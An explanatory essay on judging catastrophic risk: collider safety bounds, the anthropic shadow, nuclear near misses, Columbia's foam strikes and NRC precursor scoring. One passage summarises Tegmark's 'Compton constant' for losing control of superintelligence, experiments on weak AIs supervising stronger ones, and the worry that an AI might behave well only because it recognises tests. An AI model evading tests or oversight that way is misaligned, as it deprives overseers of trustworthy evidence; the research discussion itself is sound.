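A small calculated probability can give the same false impression as NASA's safety factor. In 1999 physicists assessed the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

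The physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and their colleagues gave theoretical reasons why this should not happen. As supporting evidence, they noted that cosmic rays have caused high-energy collisions on the Moon's surface for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. They used this to derive upper bounds on the risk from running the collider for ten years. Under one set of pessimistic assumptions, the bound was about 1 in 10,000, which they wrote still left "a comfortable margin of error".

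Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 600,000 deaths on average. Another group had calculated a much tighter bound of 1 in 50 million, but even that amounts to 120 deaths. Kent thought the government would never have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

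He later suggested how the mistake might have happened. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's survival would be practically impossible. But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

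Kent stressed that these figures were upper bounds, not estimates. Busza and his colleagues thought the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves, and if those arguments were right, the real risk was zero. After Kent's criticism, they removed the reassuring phrase, tightened the bounds tenfold and declined to judge what level of risk was acceptable. However, Kent understood that the American government had based its approval of the experiments partly on the first version.

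The 1 in 10,000 figure for the collider was the largest risk that one set of assumptions could not rule out. It was not a measured distance from a known point of failure. An engineer who knows that a wing breaks at 1.54 times its expected load knows how much extra load the wing can bear, whereas a low probability may reflect only the argument that produced it. The calculation also included nothing that would have stopped a strangelet if the collider had made one.

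### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead also has to consider what might happen if the argument is wrong:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

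X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given", so P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound.

In their example, a report calculates the risk as one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and again chooses 1 in 1,000. The total is

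(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the scientists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

A second, independent argument would help much more. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both were flawed was still 1 in 1,000, the second term would fall to one in a billion. But Kent noticed that the evidence from the Moon relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical case for the collider, so an error in that physics might have undermined both.

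A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That estimate comes from biomedical research, and the rate in physics may be lower. Even leading experts have made serious mistakes when the stakes were obvious. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American weapons designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb produced 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

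The Brookhaven safety case also ignored the anthropic shadow. This flaw went unnoticed until the collider had been running for five years, when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out. They corrected for it and still found that the risk was tiny.

The formula also has a weakness, because the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is usually a guess. A critic can make almost any experiment look reckless by putting it at 10%, and a supporter can make the risk look negligible by choosing one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that we often have very little idea what this number should be. One worry is that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody can describe how a pencil would destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe as dropping it.

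The argument shows that a claimed risk of one in a billion needs evidence that the claim itself is reliable. Without that evidence, a regulator cannot know whether a technology meets the limit. The argument doesn't show that a collider or any other technology is dangerous.

### Whether existential risk can have a limit

A regulator could try to extend the existing limits to an existential catastrophe. HSE's figure of one accident in 5,000 years that kills 50 people averages one death per hundred years. Keeping that average for a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people would mean accepting a risk of no more than 1 in 800 billion a year. This is only an illustration, because HSE warns that its figure may not be valid for risks very different from those of a large industrial site.

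Kent started from British limits on radioactive waste, which are meant to keep the risk of killing about five people below one in a million a year. He argued that consistency would require a risk of global catastrophe well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and below 1 in 10²² if future generations count equally. Some people involved in collider policy discussed a much looser "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from a large asteroid. Kent put that risk at about one in a billion a year. He was unconvinced by the test, because an unavoidable danger doesn't normally justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

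The limits in these proposals differ by a factor of about ten trillion. The gap comes from different judgments about the value of future lives and about whether natural dangers are a fair comparison, so better physics would not close it. HSE itself thinks that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, reject the idea that there is any level of reliability at which existential risks become acceptable. They measure reliability in "nines":

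k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the probability of success and k is the number of nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. Each additional nine cuts the probability of failure by a factor of ten. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, it also makes a civilisation's expected lifetime ten times longer. Going from a 1% annual risk to 0.1% adds 900 years to the expected lifetime, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 9,000, so Hendrycks and Mazeika see no steep decline in the value of further improvement.

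The number of nines means little unless the period is stated. Two nines a year, the constant 1% risk discussed earlier, amount to about a fifth of a nine over a century. A society needs three nines a year to have about one nine over a century.

Their proposal resembles the British system without its bottom region. A developer would have to keep reducing the risk and could never declare it small enough to ignore. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which permanent survival is possible only if the risk keeps falling. But a requirement to keep improving doesn't settle whether a company may switch on a particular system next month, so the rule still needs a maximum risk above which nobody may proceed.

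### Compton's limit and Tegmark's proposal

Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders of the American atomic bomb project, apparently had such a limit. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off an unstoppable reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a 1959 magazine article, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

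Probably no one calculated such a figure. The Los Alamos report on the question gave strong physical reasons why the atmosphere would not ignite, but it gave no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent infers that Compton did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck's article. If so, Compton was willing to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, given the world's population in 1945, and he could not tell whether the test met his limit.

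In May 2025 Tegmark, who had helped correct the Brookhaven argument, asked AI companies to do a similar calculation before building superintelligence. He called the probability that people would lose control of such a system the "Compton constant", and his own estimate of it was about 90%. He wanted companies to publish a percentage, not just say they felt good about their methods, and he hoped that agreement among several companies would create political pressure for shared safety rules.

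Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tried to measure part of the problem. They studied games in which a weaker AI system supervised a stronger one, including a debate and a search for malicious code, and estimated how often supervision would succeed as the gap in ability grew. For one fairly large gap, they put the weaker side's chance of success at about 52% in the debate and around 10% in the code game. These results give some idea of how supervision deteriorates, but a company can't use them to estimate the probability of losing control of a real superintelligence without assuming that the games resemble the real situation.

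The main objection to a Compton constant is that nobody could check it. Even in aviation, direct testing would not be enough. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years with a single aircraft. They therefore test the parts, calculate how often combinations of failures should occur and compare the results with experience in service. Superintelligence has no service record and no agreed list of parts that could fail. Unlike an aircraft part, it might also behave well in tests because it recognised them.

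The formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows why a low risk estimate would offer little reassurance. A company might calculate a one in a million risk of losing control. If there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about 1%, and the company's figure contributes almost none of it.

However, a figure that nobody can validate may still be enough to justify stopping a project. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, spread evenly over the decade, is more than a hundred times HSE's annual limit for the public. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit. Critics who want proof of the exact number before acting on it are asking for more precision than the decision requires. A developer claiming that the risk was safely below one in a million could not rely on such an uncertain estimate,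 because the developer has to show that the number is right.

Making the calculation could also be useful in itself. A company that had to publish its reasoning would have to identify the favourable assumptions behind its answer, and outsiders could challenge them. According to the NRC history, the commission's advisers defended reactor safety goals on similar grounds, as they thought imperfect risk analysis still led to more consistent decisions than having none. Kent recommended that people agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it take part in the debate. Otherwise the people who want to proceed can choose a limit they already expect to meet.

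Aviation regulators don't require a probability when they have no credible way to calculate one. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024) explains that too many factors can lead to an emergency evacuation to determine how likely each scenario is. The FAA therefore exempts certain evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from the probability requirements, and instead asks manufacturers for particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. A regulator of advanced AI could likewise require specific barriers and evidence that they work, even if nobody could calculate a credible Compton constant.

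## Whether a record without catastrophe is evidence of safety

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People who attribute this to control treat those 81 years as evidence that the weapons are safely managed, while people who attribute it to luck reply that a dangerous world could have had the same record. Both can be right, because 81 years without such use rules out some levels of danger but not others.

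### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Suppose the hazard rate for nuclear use is the same number, h, every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of 81 quiet years is then

(1 − h)⁸¹

At a rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a record this clean is 92%. At 1% it is 44%, and at 10% it is about one in 5,000. At 3.6% it is 5%, and any higher rate would make it less than 5%, so statisticians would call 3.6% the 95% upper bound. This does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 3.6%, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before considering the record.

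The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives a single estimate. If an event has happened s times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of nuclear use, after 81 years without it, at 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% a year was equally plausible at the outset, so the best estimate in 1945 was 50% a year, which few people would have believed. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100% and gives an estimate of 0.6%. The record can't show which starting assumption was right.

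The record also hardly distinguishes between an annual rate of 0.1% and one of 1%. A world with the lower rate is only about twice as likely to have gone 81 years without nuclear use, although it would probably get through another century without it and a world with the higher rate probably wouldn't.

The assumption of a constant rate is false, since the danger was higher in October 1962 than in most other months. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, point out that when a rate varies, this kind of calculation puts an upper bound only on its average over the whole period. An average below 3.6% is consistent with a 30% risk in one year. It also doesn't show what the risk is in 2026, now that the last treaty limits on American and Russian strategic arsenals have lapsed.

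The 3.6% and 1.2% figures depend only on the number of years without a catastrophe, so they can't distinguish luck from control. One country's warning system might raise one serious false alarm a year, with officers who keep 99 out of 100 of them from causing a catastrophe. Another country might have one such alarm a century and nobody to stop it. Both have a hazard rate of about 1% a year and the same 44% chance of a clean record, even though the first relies on its officers and the second is safe only while no alarm occurs.

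These figures cover any use of a nuclear weapon in war. An existential catastrophe would be much rarer, with the further problem that nobody would be left to keep a record.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate how often observer-destroying catastrophes happen, with asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions among their examples. Researchers estimate the risk of such events from how often they have happened, but researchers exist only on planets whose inhabitants survived.

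Their main example involves an eruption with a 50% chance of happening in each period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Among 1,000 planets like the Earth, eruptions occur on 500 in one period, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Geologists therefore find traces of an eruption on 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in eleven. The true chance was one in two, so the record seems to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) sets out to refute this example.

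The deadlier the event, the larger this factor becomes. If every eruption killed everyone, any surviving geologists would find no eruptions in the record, whatever the true rate. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had made the same point about cosmic disasters in 2005. If intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to appear, they wrote, then the Earth's survival for that long can't by itself rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years.

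### Thomas's objection

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the arithmetic but denies that the record misleads anyone. He argues that survival is itself evidence. A planet with frequent deadly eruptions will probably lose its inhabitants, so geologists who are alive after many periods already have reason to think that eruptions are rare.

Suppose geologists know that the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven, and they consider both equally likely. They look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, exactly the number expected at the lower rate.

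- At the higher rate, life had a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven periods. At the lower rate it had a 39% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Among planets that survived, 39% of those with the higher rate would have had exactly one eruption, against 10% of those with the lower rate. The single eruption therefore favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.

Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 for the lower rate. The second step, the anthropic shadow, raises the estimate, but the first step lowers it by much more. Together, the two steps give the geologists the same estimate as a simple count of eruptions would. Thomas thinks that Ćirković and colleagues attended to the second step and neglected the first, although he finds their exact position hard to decipher.

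He also imagines Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there are no eruptions. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so her record has no anthropic shadow. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same facts as Jill. If the record supports a low eruption rate for her, it is hard to see why it should support a higher one for him just because he would not have been alive to see a different record.

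Defenders of the anthropic shadow could compare Jack to a researcher who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher learns almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had survived. But if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, the diet would look very good. Thomas uses both versions to show that survivorship bias depends on how the sample was chosen. He thinks neither is exactly like Jack's situation, so the comparison alone can't show whether Jack's record is misleading.

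Thomas's argument has one contested premise. If eruptions affect how many people ever live, then someone who doesn't yet know who or where they are can change their probability of an eruption on learning "I am Jack", because any particular identity is more likely in a world with few people. Philosophers disagree about how to handle this. Thomas prefers that, in ordinary situations, beliefs match known chances and don't depend on what someone ignorant of their own identity would think. That seems reasonable, since otherwise even an estimate of a coin's bias could depend on how the tosses affected population size.

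*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the dispute to the Cold War, using an example with two equally likely kinds of world. In one, a cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction, and in the other the chance is 10%. According to the anthropic shadow argument, survivors should still think both kinds equally likely. By ordinary reasoning, the chance that they live in the more dangerous world drops from 50% to about 1%, because the safer world was 90 times as likely to survive.

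The example assumes an extreme contrast between the two possible risks. If the risks were 30% and 10%, surviving would lower the probability of the more dangerous world only from 50% to 44%. So even if Thomas is completely right, surviving the Cold War is strong evidence against near-certain extinction but only weak evidence against a smaller risk that no regulator would accept.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

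A much longer record supports much stronger conclusions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the age of the human species to limit the total risk of extinction from natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of. If the extinction rate is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. For a species 200,000 years old, this probability falls to one in ten when μ is about 1 in 87,000, and to one in a million when μ is about 1 in 14,000. They therefore conclude that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the first figure to 1 in 870,000.

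The researchers tested how far the anthropic shadow could distort the result. Early humans could not date fossils, so the species had to last long enough to produce people who could study its history. The researchers modelled the emergence of such people in four ways: by chance at a steady rate, by chance at a rising rate, after several chance events in a row, or after a fixed length of time.

If scientists emerge by chance at a steady rate, the bias is small. Even if their emergence would normally take billions of years, the bounds on the extinction rate change by less than a factor of two. This is because in a very dangerous world, the lucky species that produced scientists would be the ones that did so early. If extinction normally comes within a thousand years and science normally takes a million, the few species that reach science will do so after about a thousand years on average, and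 will look back on a much shorter history than humans do.

The bias becomes serious only if science could hardly have arrived early. In the extreme case, the fixed-time model, every species needs about 200,000 years to develop science. All surviving scientists would then find a history at least that long, whatever the extinction rate, so its length would not be evidence of a low rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such fixed timing implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is less than one in a hundred million, and it is odd to allow for that much luck while ruling out an unusually early start to science. The archaeological record also suggests that timing varied. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years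 ago.

They then checked the bound against records that the shadow should affect less, because the fate of other species has little bearing on whether humans exist to study it. Fossils suggest that mammal species go extinct at a rate of at most 1.8 per million species-years, well below the bound. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Only one figure seemed to conflict with the bound. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which is more often than the bound would allow if each one caused extinction. But the largest eruption of the past two million years occurred 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

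Thomas thinks that the correction for bias was unnecessary. In his analysis, the probability of all the evidence, including the fact that humans have had time to become scientists, gives exactly the same bound as the simple calculation. The two papers therefore disagree about the method but agree that natural extinction is very unlikely in any given year. The position on other claims is less uniform:

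| Claim | If there is an anthropic shadow | If Thomas is right |
|---|---|---|
| The average rate of nuclear use since 1945 was below about 3.6% a year | Nearly unaffected, because most uses would have left people to record them | Stands, with its other assumptions |
| Extinction through nuclear war was unlikely during those years | The record gives no support | The record gives the weak support that any 81 years would |
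| Past frequencies show how often events occur that could end all life | They understate the rate, and more so for deadlier events | They are reliable if the record is long |
| Natural extinction has a probability below 1 in 87,000 a year | Stands unless science had almost no chance of arriving early | Stands |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it doesn't show that man-made risks are small. Applied to 81 years of nuclear weapons, with the same modest standard of evidence that gave 1 in 87,000, their calculation rules out only rates above about 1 in 36 a year. They suggest that man-made risks are probably well above natural ones. If Kennedy was right about the odds of war in 1962, and one nuclear war in a thousand causes extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious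 bound on all natural risks combined.

### Twenty near misses or none

Near misses provide information that a count of years without catastrophe leaves out. The two imaginary countries with a 1% hazard rate have both gone 81 years without a catastrophe, but one has stopped about 80 alarms and the other has probably had one or none.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a country's barriers are either dependable, with 1% of near misses ending in catastrophe, or fragile, with 10% ending in catastrophe. Before looking at the record, an investigator considers the two possibilities equally likely.

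In a country that has had twenty near misses and no catastrophe, dependable barriers would have produced that result 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and fragile ones 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The probability that the barriers are dependable rises from 50% to 87%:

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12) ≈ 0.87

The chance that the next near miss will end in catastrophe is now about 2.2%, averaged over the two possibilities. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a near miss next year is 21/83, or about 25%. Multiplying these two chances gives an annual risk of catastrophe of about 0.55%.

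In a country with no near misses, the investigator has learned nothing about the barriers, so the chance that a near miss would end in catastrophe is still 5.5%. But near misses seem to be rare there, and the chance of one next year is 1/83, or 1.2%. Multiplying the two gives an annual risk of catastrophe of about 0.07%.

The country with twenty near misses is therefore about eight times as dangerous, even though there is better evidence that its barriers work. This explains how people who believe in luck and people who believe in control can cite the same incidents. The first group focuses on how often something went wrong and the second on how often somebody or something stopped it, but an estimate of the risk has to include both.

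The calculation treats all twenty near misses as equally close, but real ones never are. If most were as far from disaster as Tertrais judged the nuclear incidents to be, they should hardly count. The calculation also assumes that a record with no near misses means none occurred. Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, examined two decades of problems on NASA's unmanned flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency put less emphasis on safety. A record with no near misses can therefore be a sign of danger, and for nuclear weapons it may also reflect secrecy.

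### How people respond to a near miss

Investigators can learn from a near miss only if they recognise it as one. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but often don't learn when they avoid failure by chance.

In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and contractors assessed a fictional manager who had rushed the launch of an unmanned spacecraft and skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but that the spacecraft kept transmitting because the sun happened to be in the right position. The rest read that the problem ended the mission. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated him about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when nothing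 had gone wrong, and lower when the mission failed.

The second experiment tested whether near misses also change what people do. Students operated a simulated Mars rover, with payoffs attached, and decided each day whether to drive. One forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and driving through such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, in which a rover had come through storms undamaged. In a 2011 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported that about three quarters of the near-miss group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

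Some optimism might have been justified. If a rover has a 40% chance of losing its wheels in each storm, it will survive three storms only 22% of the time, so surviving three would be a reason to suspect that 40% was too high. But both groups said they believed the 40% figure. The near misses had made the students more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it. Dillon and Tinsley describe this as a difference between the risk people feel and the risk they calculate.

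Later work found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. They asked people to make decisions about a house in a hurricane's path, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig threatened by a storm. In the hurricane scenarios, one description of the earlier storms left the house undamaged, while another added that a tree had fallen on a neighbour's car. Participants who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

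The evidence from outside these experiments is more mixed. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods and hurricanes. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha had missed them and Hurricane Fran was approaching, and found no sign that the first storm had made them ignore warnings about the second. Dillon cites their study in *Close encounters* when explaining that the kind of near miss matters. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reports that research on farm accidents is also divided. Some studies found that farmers became more cautious after a close call, while others found that they felt more in control and expected future injuries to be less serious.

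Near misses don't always make people complacent, but people who come through one unharmed can easily draw the wrong lesson. The experiments also don't imply that every close call should be described as a near disaster. If Miles is right that Moscow was calm during Able Archer, saying that the exercise nearly caused a war would encourage caution on the basis of a mistake.

### The foam that struck Columbia

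According to Tinsley, many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses that people failed to learn from. Studying only disasters makes this pattern seem stronger than it is, because nobody investigates all the near misses that led to nothing. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is still a good example, because NASA had a long record of the same kind of near miss and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

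Insulating foam covered the space shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's original specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the orbiter's heat shield was fragile, but foam came off from the first flight onwards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in 2003, found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Shuttles kept returning with dented tiles, which technicians repaired, and managers came to regard foam as a maintenance problem. As with Challenger's O-rings, they took the shuttles' safe return as proof that the damage was tolerable.

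In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off the ramp covering one of the struts between the shuttle Atlantis and its fuel tank, and hit the base of a booster rocket. Managers asked for a study but continued shuttle flights before it was finished. On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam from the same part of Columbia's tank struck the leading edge of the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

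The calculation used for nuclear weapons also shows how little NASA's record had proved about the foam. About sixty safe landings after known foam losses are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as nearly 5% each time. But most of those losses involved small pieces. Investigators knew of only six earlier flights on which foam had come off that ramp, and six safe landings rule out only a chance of disaster above 39% at the same level.

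NASA could have learned more by testing the wing. In July 2003 investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel at about 850 kilometres an hour, and it made a hole roughly 40 centimetres across.

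## How to measure how far an outcome depended on luck

The calculation that compared twenty near misses with none assumed that every near miss came equally close to catastrophe. Reactor regulators and air safety investigators don't need this assumption because they score each incident separately. The regulators estimate how likely the incident was to end in disaster, given what had already gone wrong, while the investigators focus on which barriers worked. Researchers have tried similar methods on nuclear war, with much less evidence.

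### How the NRC scores a reactor incident

In 1978 a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk advised the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of data from working plants. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme was mainly meant to evaluate the combined risk from all American reactors.

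A precursor is an incident that goes part of the way towards damaging a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how analysts find and score precursors. They start with the incident reports that plant operators must submit, and screen out about 85% of them. For each incident that needs a detailed analysis, they use a risk model of that plant. The model branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and gives each failure a probability.

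The analyst then changes the model to match the incident. Anything that went wrong gets a probability of 1. Equipment that worked, or that nobody needed, keeps its usual chance of failing, because it might have failed that day. The result is the conditional core damage probability.

In February 1996, for example, a transformer shorted out during a storm and the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina lost its outside power. One of its emergency diesel generators could not supply its part of the plant until operators closed a breaker two hours and 25 minutes later. Suppose that the other generator fails 2% of the time, and that the crew would then fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. The loss of power and the first generator's failure have already happened, so the calculation is

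1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

The last two inputs are invented so that the result matches the NRC's actual score for Catawba, 2 in 1,000, which came from a model with many more branches.

When equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, which can be longer than anyone realised. An emergency generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the last test it passed, and another generator may have been out for maintenance during part of that month. The NRC calculates the risk from the overlap even though the plant ran normally throughout.

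An incident normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page calls it an important precursor from 1 in 10,000 and a significant precursor from 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. Five of them show how different the routes to an accident can be:

| Reactor and date | What had gone wrong | NRC's score |
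|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, June 1985 | The main water supply to the steam generators failed, and an operator's error cut off the emergency supply | 10 in 1,000 |
| Shearon Harris, April 1991 | Damaged valves and pipes would have diverted emergency cooling water away from the reactor | 6 in 1,000 |
| Wolf Creek, September 1994 | Operators carried out two procedures at once and drained 9,200 gallons of coolant | 3 in 1,000 |
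| Catawba 2, February 1996 | Outside power failed, and one emergency generator could not supply its circuit | 2 in 1,000 |
| Davis-Besse, February 2002 | Nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and two emergency cooling systems might not have worked | 6 in 1,000 |

Analysts consider faults together because each can make the others more dangerous, as the 2002 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows. Leaking coolant had corroded the reactor vessel's steel lid until, in one place, only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed to collect the escaping water and pump it back into the reactor. But debris could have clogged the screen over the sump where the water collected, and the pumps might have failed as well.

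A score of 6 in 1,000 means that the plant would probably have avoided core damage from the same faults more than 99 times in 100. By Rescher's formula, the luck was only 0.6% of the stake. Someone who measures luck by how close the plant came to an accident would be more alarmed, because a slightly thinner lining might have burst. The stake was also smaller than the word "catastrophe" suggests, since the core at Three Mile Island partly melted without injuring anyone.

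Davis-Besse is the most recent of seven significant precursors that the NRC lists from June 1985 onwards. If the scores for these seven are right, the chance of getting through all of them without core damage was about 97%. Including smaller precursors would lower this figure somewhat, and an older NRC report counted 149 precursors of all sizes in a single decade. Still, the American nuclear industry seems to have needed fairly little luck to avoid core damage since 1985.

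An earlier incident needed far more luck. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled so much equipment that workers had to improvise repairs to keep a reactor cool. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that no rule required the warehouse to stock the spares they needed. The workers relied on pumps and power supplies that were tested less than safety equipment, and a single mistake could have used up the little time they had. In 1982 the NRC estimated that another fire disabling as much equipment would have a 39% chance of causing core damage.

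The NRC's method also helps account for improvisation. An analyst first calculates the score as if the crew made no attempt to recover, then recalculates it to include what they could realistically have done. A large difference between the two results would show that the plant depended on its crew's ingenuity. No one has comparable figures for the man who drove his car onto the runway at Volk Field.

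The scores omit some dangers. The NRC did not include earthquakes in its analyses of faulty equipment until 2018, or high winds until 2020. Most plant models still omit internal fires and floods, so analysts estimate those risks more roughly. Analysts look back no more than a year for overlapping faults. Operators usually don't have to report the failure of one part of a system that has a backup, so some overlaps may never become known.

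### Two aircraft near Ely

The UK Airprox Board examines incidents in which a pilot or air traffic controller thought that aircraft had come dangerously close. In 2024 it assessed 298 of them and found a risk of collision in 120, according to its *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace*.

The board does not use a model to ask what else might have failed. The UK Airprox Board's *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019) tells members to stick to what happened and not to speculate about anything better or worse. They also ignore how many people a collision would have killed. They then choose one of five categories, which the UK Airprox Board's *Contributory factors and risk ratings* page still uses:

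| Category | Finding | Part that chance may have played |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious risk of collision | Providence "played a major part", or separation fell to the bare minimum |
| B | Safety not assured | Chance, misjudgement or inaction greatly reduced the margin, or a pilot averted a likely collision at the last minute |
| C | No risk of collision | Fortunate circumstances or early action kept the aircraft apart |
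| D | Not enough reliable information to decide | Unknown |
| E | Normal safety standards applied | None of note |

The category letter alone doesn't show how much an outcome depended on luck, because fortunate circumstances can also put an incident in category C. To assess that, the board separately examines nine barriers, including air traffic control, electronic warnings and the pilots' lookout. Members judge how far each barrier was available and how well it worked.

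Each barrier also has a weight, which represents its share of a perfect defence. Keeping a lookout counts for 5% in controlled airspace and 20% in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots have less help from controllers. The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox barrier assessment* stresses that these weights are the opinions of experienced pilots and controllers and were not calculated. A weight of 20% therefore does not mean that a barrier prevents 20% of collisions.

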